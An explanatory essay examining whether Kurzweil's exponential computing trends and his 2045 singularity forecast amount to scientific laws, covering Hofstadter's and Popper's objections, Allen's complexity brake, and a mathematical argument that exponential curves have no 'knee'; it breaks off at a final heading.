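# Are exponential technology trends scientific laws? The dispute over singularity forecasts and the "knee" of the curve

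## Exponential trends and the forecast of a singularity

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast that it transforms human life or makes the future beyond it unforeseeable. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, and in the 1980s the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge adopted the word "singularity" for such an event.

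Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is the best-known forecaster of a singularity, which he expects in 2045. He bases that date mainly on the amount of computing a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially for more than a century and which he expects to keep growing that way. The most famous part of this trend is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Critics have objected that such a trend is not a law of nature, and much of the argument is about the shapes of curves.

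### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, then stays the same however large it gets. If y₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after time t is

y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

Savings at a fixed rate of interest behave this way, and so do bacteria with plenty of food. Bacteria in a closed dish eventually run short, and their numbers follow an S-curve, or logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially, slows and levels off at a ceiling. With K for the ceiling and T for the doubling time at the outset, the formula is

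y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

The percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling. When the quantity is halfway there, it grows at half its original percentage rate.

Hyperbolic growth goes the other way. It belongs to superexponential growth, meaning growth whose doubling time shrinks as it proceeds, and it is an extreme case because it would reach infinity at a finite date. Call that date D:

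y(t) = y₀ · D / (D − t)

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six years, the next takes three and the one after that takes eighteen months, so infinitely many doublings fit into twelve years.

All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every unit of time, the logistic initially grows at almost the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at time 12.

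| Time | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Hyperbolic (infinite at 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | no finite value |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | – |

At time 6 the logistic is within about 6 percent of the exponential, but by time 10 it is only half the exponential. The hyperbolic column appears to grow slowest until almost the end, then passes 120 at time 11.9 and 12,000 at time 11.999.

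On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, exponential and hyperbolic growth look rather alike, with a long flat stretch and then a steep climb. The logistic looks like a stretched S. The three are easier to distinguish on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line. The logistic runs straight at first and then levels off, while the hyperbolic curve bends upwards and becomes vertical at date D. Forecasters like the logarithmic scale because, if the points lie on a straight line, they can make a forecast by extending it with a ruler.

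Kurzweil expects technology to grow at finite rates, unlike the hyperbolic formula, which reaches infinity. He illustrates the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches zero, but he adds that technological growth will only look vertical to people living through it. Nearly two decades later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, he called the term a metaphor for a change too radical for present-day intelligence to comprehend.

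### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage helps to build the next. Engineers use this year's computers to design next year's, so better computers bring still better ones sooner. As computing becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more investment, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil treats biological evolution as an earlier instance of the same process. He grants that any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, but claims that another method takes over when one nears its limit, so overall growth continues.

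The essay puts the loops into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too and multiplies the growth of knowledge by it. The outcome is what he calls double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. That is superexponential but not hyperbolic, since the doubling time keeps shrinking and yet the value is finite on every date. (The formula he prints for this case simplifies to an exponential of t², which is slower. Solving his equations does give the double exponential.)

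The predicted growth depends heavily on the assumption that power is proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If power rose with the square of knowledge, even the simpler loop, without the growing budget, would produce hyperbolic growth. If each addition to knowledge added less power than the last, that loop would produce slower than exponential growth. The equations show how growth depends on the strength of the feedback, but that strength can only be determined from data.

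For data, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by their price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. On a logarithmic scale he got a line that curved upwards. By his reckoning the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. The curve he fitted to the machines is

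calculations per second per thousand dollars = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This works out to a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2049.

Few people expect what the curve implies, and Kurzweil blames the "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that the current pace of change will hold. Any short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so everyday experience supports the mistake. He prefers the "historical exponential" view, which assumes that progress will keep accelerating. His favourite illustration is the Human Genome Project. By his account, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. The job would have taken ten thousand years at a constant speed, but only fourteen if the speed doubled every year.

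Kurzweil applies the same exponential reasoning to technology as a whole. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, compared with 100 years if the rate stays constant. The 20,000 figure counts each decade at the rate it ends with. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years, which hardly affects his point. The more important problem is that "progress" has no agreed unit. Computing performance can be measured in calculations per second per dollar, which is why the forecast relies mostly on computing.

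People are bad at forecasting particular inventions, which is an obvious reason to doubt that technology trends are predictable. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) concedes that nobody can reliably say which company, product or technical standard will win. He compares technological progress to a gas, in which the path of one molecule is unpredictable but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole very well. On this view, the unpredictable results of individual projects average out into a smooth curve.

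### From a computing trend to a date

The 2001 essay did not yet name 2045. It had a thousand dollars buying the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and that of the entire human race around 2049, and both dates do follow from the fitted curve. The 2045 date came with the 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument. With the arithmetic filled in, it runs like this:

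1. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world, which spent over 10¹¹ dollars a year on computation in the mid-2000s, will spend 10¹² a year by 2030. That is a billion lots of a thousand dollars.
3. Each year's new hardware will therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, and perhaps as much as 10²⁹.
4. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. In the early 2030s a single year's production will match all of living humanity.
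5. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production will be a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
6. An expansion on that scale is a profound and disruptive transformation. The singularity therefore falls in 2045.

The forecast date is not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He acknowledges estimates a hundred times lower than his later round figure of 10¹⁶. A hundredfold error equals fewer than seven doublings, so if computing power doubles every year, it would move the date by less than seven years.

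Getting from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings. In 2005 Kurzweil gave the doubling time of information technology as about a year, and at that pace thirty doublings would take until the early 2060s. Starting from the top of the range in step 3 removes ten doublings and moves the date to the early 2050s. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, the doubling time has to keep shrinking, as it does in his double exponential. In a plain exponential, which is a straight line on the logarithmic plot, the doubling time stays constant.

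In 2024 Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when his 2005 book came out, and he put the current doubling time of price-performance at about sixteen months. That growth is very fast, but it is somewhat slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2005, whereas under a double exponential it should have become faster.

Step 6 is a judgement, not a calculation. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold surplus of machine computation should mark the singularity when parity in the early 2030s does not. It suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. A smaller objection is that the argument compares human brains with the hardware produced in a year rather than with all the hardware in use. The two quantities of hardware are probably close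 if machines last only a few years.

None of the six steps would make the hardware intelligent. Kurzweil agrees that raw capacity is necessary but not sufficient, and in 2005 he expected the missing software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, effective models of every region of the brain would exist by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that this shows that software progress is fast, but not that it will be fast enough to keep up with the hardware. The AI systems that Kurzweil cited in 2024 as signs that his forecast was on schedule, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, learned mostly from text and owe little to brain scans. Whether they count for or against his forecast depends on how much of it was about how the software would be developed.

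Kurzweil derives his other date, 2029 for human-level AI, from hardware and software together. He first published it in 1999 as the year by which a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a text conversation. In an interview about his 2024 book, he told the American radio programme Science Friday that he had also meant artificial general intelligence, a computer able to do anything a human can. The 2024 book repeats both 2029 and 2045. He still stood by his forecast in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

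### Law, knee and plateau

Three questions about this forecast are easy to run together, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

A scientific law states what happens whenever given conditions hold, while a trend is a pattern observed in one period of history that may not continue. Steps 1, 2 and 5 all extend a past pattern into the future, so how much confidence they deserve depends on whether Kurzweil has found a law or a trend.

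Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where slow growth turns steep, and in 2024 he wrote that the steepening had begun in the early 2020s. Even a curve that follows a strict law could lack such a point.

A coming plateau may be hard to detect in early data. In the table, the logistic and the exponential differ by 6 percent when the logistic is 6 percent of the way to its ceiling, and real measurements often scatter by more than that.

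## Hofstadter's objection that a trend is not a law, and the replies

At a May 2006 conference where Kurzweil had just spoken, Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that a trend is not a law. A forecaster can extend exponential growth in computing power to 2045 without further argument if a law governs it, but needs a separate reason to expect the growth to last that long if it is only a trend.

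### The talk at Stanford

The conference was the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event at Stanford University. A mailing-list notice, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), advertised Kurzweil as keynote speaker. MIRI, the research institute that founded the conference with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, lists the talks on its page *Singularity Summit*, which includes an audio recording of Hofstadter's "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* places Hofstadter directly after Kurzweil, who had another slot at the end. Boing Boing (2007) reported that full video was also online.

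Later summaries of the recording attribute three criticisms to Hofstadter: that Kurzweil's case lacks rigour, that exponential growth in technology does not have the standing of a law of physics, and that an exponential curve never has a "knee". Three accounts by people in the audience don't mention laws, so that point seems to have made less impression on the day than it has since. *Is the singularity near?*, by a science blogger, says his best point was that the subject needs much more rigorous discussion. *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), a blog post from the next day, describes the cartoons he used against the prediction that people will upload their minds to computers. In *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (2008), a discussion that the user msg started on the forum Hacker News, a third audience member recalled that he politely demolished Kurzweil's mathematics over the missing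 knee, while another commenter found the attack a bit unfair.

According to *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blogger's account of the video, Hofstadter doubted the short timescales and the promises of immortality, but he was troubled that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor argued seriously against them. He did not rule out a singularity in the distant future. He had always held that a brain is a physical machine and that a computer could in principle do what it does, so he and Kurzweil disagreed about dates and evidence, but hardly at all about what is possible.

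Hofstadter organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and he set out his philosophical reservations in an essay, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity". In an interview with *American Scientist* around the time of his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, he said that the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec mix good ideas with rubbish, and that the mixture is hard to separate because both men are clever. He also asked what "a thousand dollars" could mean once machines have superseded humanity.

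That last question is a serious one for Kurzweil, because a price exists only in an economy with buyers, sellers and wages, and he expects machine intelligence to transform that economy before 2045. So he is extending the price of computing into a period when, by his own account, the conditions that made it meaningful may no longer exist. He could switch to a physical measure such as calculations per joule of energy, but he would then need new historical data, because his century-long curve is in dollars.

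### What a law does that a trend does not

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) describes the singularity as the result of taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Whether this kind of reasoning is justified is an old question in the philosophy of history. Karl Popper gave the best-known answer in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He argued against the belief that history follows laws of development that scholars can use to predict its future.

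Popper contrasted such laws with mere trends, such as population growth. "The population of this country grew throughout the century" may be true and important, but it implies nothing about the next century, and Popper warned that a trend that has lasted for hundreds of years may change within a decade. The growth rate of the world's population was rising when he wrote, peaked in the 1960s at around 2 percent a year, and has since fallen by more than half.

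Popper accepted that trends exist and can be explained. An explained trend lasts as long as certain conditions last. Scientists predict what will happen if particular conditions hold, and Popper complained that the prophets of history forget the conditions.

A gas law is a useful comparison. Halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. This law holds only under stated conditions, and fails when the gas is very dense or close to turning liquid. It supports "what if" claims about gas that nobody has compressed. It also has a mechanism, since molecules in half the space hit each part of the wall twice as often.

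In *Kurzweil's Law*, written when the website Edge asked thinkers to name a law of their own, Kurzweil (2004) tries to meet this standard. He argues that an evolutionary process builds on its own earlier results and, as an open system, can draw variety from the disorder around it. He uses this second point to answer the worry that growing order would break the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system cannot decrease. He concludes that "order" increases exponentially in any evolutionary process. By order he means information that fits a purpose, and he measures it by how well the information fits.

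Kurzweil's 2004 statement therefore gives conditions and a mechanism, which is more than a trend line fitted to data. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion relies on the same kind of feedback, and nobody seriously disputes that engineers use computers to design computers. But this feedback alone does not establish that growth is exponential. Kurzweil's 2001 equations produced exponential growth only because he assumed that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, and the 2004 statement repeats the conclusion without the equations.

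Order also has no unit, so nobody can check whether its growth is exponential or merely fast. One can perhaps say that an eye fits its purpose better than a light-sensitive patch of skin, but not that it fits forty times better. Kurzweil's treatment of setbacks makes his claim even harder to check. He writes that asteroid impacts increased chaos for a time but ended up deepening the order that evolution creates. He treats the slowdown of a particular technology as the normal end of its S-curve, during which pressure for a successor builds. Since he accounts for both mass extinctions and stagnating industries in advance, it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the general law.

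The version about computing is much more exposed, since anyone can measure the doubling time, and that is to Kurzweil's credit.

The question of how far the law extends beyond computers came up at the 2007 summit. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, pointed out that world output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year over the previous century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. According to Reason (2007), Kurzweil replied that his projections of acceleration generally concern information technology, and that output figures miss how much products have improved. *Reason* gives the example of the Apple II, which cost about $7,800 in 2007 dollars when it came out in 1977, compared with $1,149 for a vastly more capable iMac.

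The point about quality is fair. (Growth of 1.6 percent a year is exponential, with a doubling time of about 44 years, so Norvig was denying only that the growth rate rises.) But the answer about information technology narrows the law's scope. In 2004 the law covered every evolutionary process from the first cells onwards, and three years later its defender relied only on the area where the data look best. A law can have a limited scope, as the gas law does, if someone states in advance where it applies and why.

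The fitted curve does worst on "what if" claims. The only variable in the formula that Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines is the calendar year, so it would give the same computing power for 2000 even if governments had spent half as much on electronics during the Cold War, or if nobody had thought of putting many transistors on one chip. His feedback equations do better because they include knowledge and spending, and less spending means slower growth. They could support real "what if" claims if someone measured the strength of the feedback.

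A scientific law can have time as its main variable. The law of radioactive decay, for example, describes an exponential decline over time. Physicists trust it because quantum mechanics explains the pattern, every sample of a given isotope decays with the same half-life, and anyone can test a new sample. Popper thought this kind of repetition essential, since someone who has watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, will not foresee the butterfly.

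Another of Popper's arguments is less of a problem for Kurzweil. Popper reasoned that the course of history depends on what people come to know, and that nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow, because predicting a discovery in full would amount to making it. Kurzweil could accept this and still forecast how much computing a dollar will buy, much as an insurer can estimate how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones. But the argument does apply to his software forecast, which depended on a particular discovery, the reverse-engineering of the brain.

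### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised the objection again in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They wrote that the law of accelerating returns is an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law, and that like other such assertions it could stop holding.

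Most of Allen and Greaves's article is about software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to succeed by 2045. Copying a brain depends on understanding it, because a copy would be of little use if no one knew how its parts behaved. That understanding advances irregularly, and it is slowed by what they called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. They thought the brake slows AI research too.

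AI Impacts found that the article offers too little support to decide whether progress is too slow. The claim that science has far to go and moves slowly does not show that it will miss a particular date. Showing that would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI.

The two halves of the case are also in some tension, because if past rates of progress cannot establish a law of acceleration, past experience of growing complexity cannot establish a law of deceleration. The complexity brake is a pattern that Allen and Greaves saw in the history of science, and they had less data for it than Kurzweil had for computing. It has not held up well as a forecast about AI, since engineers took the third route, building from scratch, and got remarkably far without first acquiring a detailed theory of human thought.

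In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's answers to these criticisms. On complexity, Kurzweil replied that the brain repeats the same structures many times, and that the genome, which holds the design, contains a fairly modest amount of information. An engineer need not simulate every molecule in an organ to reproduce what it does. On software, he cited a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. One hand-picked problem cannot represent software in general, but it is a counterexample to the idea that software never improves as fast as hardware.

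He then took up the charge that his law is not a physical law. He answered that most scientific laws are not physical laws either, but emerge from large numbers of events at a finer level, as in thermodynamics. *Accelerating Change* (2005), a listener's notes on one of his talks, records him making the same comparison between technology and a gas six years earlier.

Thermodynamics is an odd example of a law that is not physical, but Kurzweil is right that such laws exist. Biologists and economists have laws that nobody could derive from the equations of particle physics, so "not a physical law" is a weak objection. Popper's objection is harder to answer because he asked whether the regularity is a law at all.

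### Projects as molecules

In the analogy, projects and inventors play the part of the molecules, and price-performance plays the part of pressure or temperature. A gas is predictable because random deviations cancel. Suppose that each of n projects contributes to the year's improvement, and that each contribution scatters around its average by a typical amount σ (the standard deviation). If the projects are independent, the average over all of them scatters by only

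σ / √n

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so its pressure fluctuates by only about one part in 10¹¹, far too little for an ordinary gauge to register. Ten thousand independent projects would reduce the scatter to a hundredth of σ, which is larger than in a gas but still very small.

Projects are not independent, though. Chip makers buy machines from the same few suppliers, hire from the same universities, suffer in the same recessions and run into the same physical limits. If ρ is the correlation between any two projects, the average scatters by

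σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

However large n becomes, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below σ√ρ. If the correlation were only 0.1, say, averaging a million projects would reduce the variation no more than averaging ten independent ones. Some projects also matter far more than others, unlike the molecules in a room, none of which changes the pressure by itself. The handful of people who invented the transistor, for example, changed the later course of computing.

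Kurzweil could reply that the curve is smooth, so the averaging must work somehow. Even if it does, averaging explains why a curve has little scatter but not which way it goes. Nobody can predict when a given bacterium in a dish will divide, yet the total number of cells, which runs to billions, follows a smooth S-curve. The same unpredictable individuals can produce a smooth exponential or an equally smooth plateau. The gas analogy therefore doesn't explain the exponential shape, and Kurzweil has to go back to his feedback argument for that.

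The gas laws also rest on repeated experiments, and Kurzweil has very little repetition to draw on. A physicist can fill a thousand flasks with different gases and heat half of them, but the history of computing has happened only once. The 49 machines on his plot all lie along that one path, and by his own law each helped to build the next, so they are not 49 independent trials. Biological evolution does not provide a second case, because he treats it as the earlier part of the same process. The closest thing to a parallel history of computing is probably the Soviet one, which stopped being separate after the Soviet authorities decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines. Comparing many different technologies comes closer to something like repeated trials, and researchers who have tried it have had mixed results.

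### Would a looser law be enough?

A defender of Kurzweil might claim only that exponential technology trends are a weaker kind of law than the gas laws. Many respectable laws hold only "other things being equal". For example, a common gut bacterium doubles its numbers about every twenty minutes, given food, warmth and room, and microbiologists use this rule every day despite its obvious exceptions.

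Microbiologists do not use the rule that bacteria double at a steady rate to forecast next week's population. A single cell that kept doubling every twenty minutes for two days would produce a mass of bacteria several thousand times as heavy as the Earth. The rule is sound, but its conditions would fail within hours. So even if the law of accelerating returns were as good as the bacterial one, a forecast for 2045 would still need the claim that its conditions will hold until then. Kurzweil makes that claim when he calls the resources behind exponential growth "relatively unbounded", because each stage supplies better tools for the next and because human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying variety. Most of the forecast depends on this claim, which cannot be settled by a general law of evolution because it concerns particular facts, such as how small transistors can get, how much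 money investors will put in, and what comes after silicon chips.

Popper was too strict about forecasting. He held that trends alone cannot support scientific predictions, yet planners rely on them constantly and often do well. According to the listener's notes from 2005, Kurzweil advised that an invention has to make sense when the project finishes, not when it starts. An engineer who begins a three-year project needs to estimate chip prices three years ahead, and a trend that has held for decades is excellent evidence for that estimate, whether or not it is a law.

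The risk grows with the length of the forecast, because errors in the growth rate compound. Over the forty years from 2005 to 2045, price-performance improves by a factor of about 10¹² if it doubles every year, 10⁹ if it doubles every sixteen months, as Kurzweil estimated in 2024, and 10⁶ if it doubles every two years. Over three years, the same doubling times give factors of 8, 4.8 and 2.8, which an engineer can plan around. A real law would fix the doubling time, or at least specify what it depends on, whereas a trend is compatible with all three doubling times and with growth stopping.

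Laws are extrapolations too, since nobody has observed gravity in the year 2045, so the difference between laws and trends is partly one of degree. Physicists have tested gravity on apples, tides, planets and spacecraft, over a huge range of masses and distances, and they can use the theory to work out what would make a planet leave its orbit. The exponential growth of computing has also continued through some changes of circumstance, including two world wars and several changes of technology. It therefore deserves more trust than a trend observed over ten uneventful years, but far less than gravity does.

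### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter used to be glad that AI was getting nowhere near the human mind. *Hofstadter on AI*, a blog post on one of his interviews, quotes him saying that he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had succeeded within a few decades, because he would have feared that human minds were not deep. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* reports that in June 2008 he said he preferred a world in which computers were still very stupid, and that Kurzweil's scenario would certainly "spell the end of human life". Hofstadter's skepticism may be wishful thinking, as critics suspect Kurzweil's forecasts are because he hopes to escape death, but neither man's wishes make his arguments any worse.

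Hofstadter was less sure in private. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, recounts that in 2014 he told Google engineers he was terrified. He still doubted the premise of the singularity but allowed that Kurzweil and his allies might be wrong only about the timescale. Chess had first made him doubt his own skepticism. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely through computing speed.

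Hofstadter publicly changed his view in June 2023, when the game designer Amy Jo Kim interviewed him for her podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*. According to the transcript in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, artificial intelligence had once seemed "infinitely far away" to him, and he had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. The accelerating progress had caught him off guard. In a passage that *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes, he compared the feeling to the approach of a tsunami and called the end of humanity conceivable. He was especially surprised that anything like deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, since he had long believed that thought depends on loops. He concluded that the human mind was less mysterious and less complex than he had supposed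 when he wrote his books.

In July he told David Brooks of the *New York Times* that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could", and that people would soon have to grant such systems some degree of consciousness. That same month he published a scathing article in *The Atlantic* about an essay GPT-4 had written in imitation of him. A person can consistently find a machine's prose hollow and dread what its successors will do.

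Hofstadter attributed his change of mind to what the machines could do. He did not argue that computing had turned out to obey Kurzweil's formula. The accelerating progress he described was something he had watched happen, which is a trend in Popper's sense. Any date for human-level AI depends on how fast technology moves and how far it has to go. Hofstadter mainly changed his estimate of the distance, which he had thought was enormous because minds are so complex. A critic can revise that estimate completely and still think that an exponential trend is not a law.

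Hofstadter withdrew his expectation about dates, but his objection stands. His experience does show that progress need not be far off just because no law guarantees it. Readers of the objection are apt to conclude that it must be, and he may have partly drawn that conclusion himself. A trend without a guarantee may also continue or speed up. His own guess of hundreds of years had no law behind it either, and it did much worse than Kurzweil's forecast of 2029.

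This gives Kurzweil's view some support but doesn't prove it. Suppose that in 2006 a sceptic thought there was a 10% chance that the growth of computing was a law, and so sure to continue, and a 50% chance that it would last until 2023 if it was only a trend. Seeing the growth last would raise the sceptic's probability that it was a law from 10% to about 18%. The growth that lasted was also only exponential, whereas Kurzweil's own law required doubling times to keep getting shorter.

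## Kurzweil's "knee of the curve"

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil calls exponential growth seductive because it starts so slowly that hardly anyone notices it. But "beyond the knee of the curve", he writes, "it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The word "knee" suggests a particular point on the curve, and therefore a date, which Kurzweil placed close to his own time. If he was right, people who judge the coming decades by the last few will underestimate how much will change, because the last few fall on the flat part of the curve.

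The blogger amitp (2005) objected almost as soon as the book was out, replying to that sentence after reading ten pages: "Exponential curves do not have knees." An internet search turned up only one other person who had noticed the problem. Hofstadter made the same objection at Stanford the following May. Anyone can prove this point, unlike most of what the two sides disagree about.

### Why an exponential has no knee

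In the exponential formula, with T for the doubling time, the value s years after time t is

y(t + s) = y₀ · 2^((t + s)/T) = 2^(s/T) · y(t)

On an exponential curve, moving forward a fixed number of years multiplies every value by the same factor, so a shift in time has the same effect as a change of vertical scale. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chart for 1971 to 1991 and a chart for 1991 to 2011 show the same curve, except that the numbers on the vertical axis are 1,024 times larger in the second.

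A rule for finding the knee should meet two requirements. The date it gives should not depend on the unit, such as whether people count transistors singly or in pairs. And if the whole history had happened two years earlier, the date should be two years earlier too. No rule can meet both requirements if the number of transistors doubles every two years. Switching from counting in pairs to counting singly doubles every figure, which gives the same curve as moving the whole history two years earlier. Under the first requirement the knee must stay where it was, but under the second it must move two years earlier.

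On a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, a change of unit slides the line up or down without bending it.

The blog post described exponentials as "scale-free", and a reader, Keith Duggar, corrected the term. An exponential has a natural time scale, its doubling time, but no date on the curve is mathematically special.

### The point of greatest curvature

People nevertheless see a knee when they look at an exponential on an ordinary chart, and the best way to rescue the idea is to define the knee as the point where the curve bends most sharply. Curvature measures how fast a curve changes direction as one moves along it:

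κ = |y″| / (1 + y′²)^(3/2)

For y = A · exp(kt), where k = ln 2 / T, the slope is ky. Call it p. The second derivative is then kp, and the curvature is

κ = kp / (1 + p²)^(3/2)

The curvature is small when the slope p is small, because the curve is nearly flat, and small again when p is large, because the curve is nearly vertical. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 1 + p² = 3p², so the curve bends most sharply at p = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The curve is then rising at an angle of about 35 degrees, which is roughly where most people would place the knee.

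The trouble is that the slope of a line on paper depends on the units. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Suppose that the number doubled every two years from then on, and draw one year and one vertical unit the same length. Then k is 0.347 per year, and the slope reaches 1/√2 when the chip has 2.04 vertical units' worth of transistors. The date of the knee follows from the choice of unit:

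| Vertical unit | Transistors at the sharpest bend | Date of the sharpest bend | Date when the slope reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transistor | 2 | 1950.7 | 1951.7 |
| A thousand | 2,040 | 1970.7 | 1971.7 |
| A million | 2.04 million | 1990.6 | 1991.6 |
| A billion | 2.04 billion | 2010.5 | 2011.5 |
| A trillion | 2.04 trillion | 2030.4 | 2031.4 |

The chips and their growth are the same in every row. Counting transistors in thousands puts the knee near 1971, counting in millions puts it near 1991, and counting in billions puts it near 2010. Counting in trillions puts it in the future, and counting single transistors puts it several years before the first integrated circuit. Every date in the table would also be about seven years later if the graph drew one month, rather than one year, as long as one vertical unit.

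A common objection is that the knee is where the slope reaches 1, because from there on the curve rises faster than it moves to the right. The last column shows this knee. The slope of an exponential grows in proportion to its value, so it takes half a doubling time, exactly one year in this example, to go from 0.71 to 1. The new knee therefore comes one year after the old one in every row and shifts in the same way when the units change. A slope of 1 means one vertical unit per year, which could be a thousand transistors a year or a million, and neither pace is more natural than the other.

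A slope of 1 is meaningful when both axes have the same unit, which is not the case on a chart of transistors against years. If life expectancy rose by more than a year every year, for example, people would gain expected time faster than they used it up. Kurzweil and other advocates of life extension call that point "longevity escape velocity".

In practice, most people stretch the vertical axis until the last data point is near the top, rather than drawing a year and a vertical unit the same length, so the position of the knee depends on where the chart ends. On a square chart of forty years of two-year doublings, the sharpest bend always comes 8.6 years before the right-hand edge, so it falls in 1996 if the chart ends in 2005 and in 2016 if the chart ends in 2025. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, whom amitp quotes, had already noticed that the knee always seems to lie in the recent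 past, and that anyone who plots the data again five years later will find that it has moved by five years.

Kurzweil dated the knee first to 2005 and then to the early 2020s, much as Jurvetson predicted. His wording may be loose enough to cover both dates, but a range of fifteen years makes the knee of little use for dating anything.

One commenter on the blog defended Kurzweil by saying he meant the knees visible on his own charts, which he had scaled to fit the period he wanted to discuss. That is probably a fair description of what he did, but it supports the objection to his claim, because a date that depends on the choice of chart is not a fact about technology.

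Kurzweil's double exponential does bend upwards on a logarithmic chart, but the position of the sharpest bend still depends on the chart's scale, because the logarithm of a double exponential is, apart from a constant, an ordinary exponential. When the formula he fitted to his 49 machines is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the sharpest bend comes in 1897 if a factor of ten is as long on the paper as ten years, and in 1972 if it is as long as four years.

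### "Always near": Kelly's essay and Kurzweil's reply

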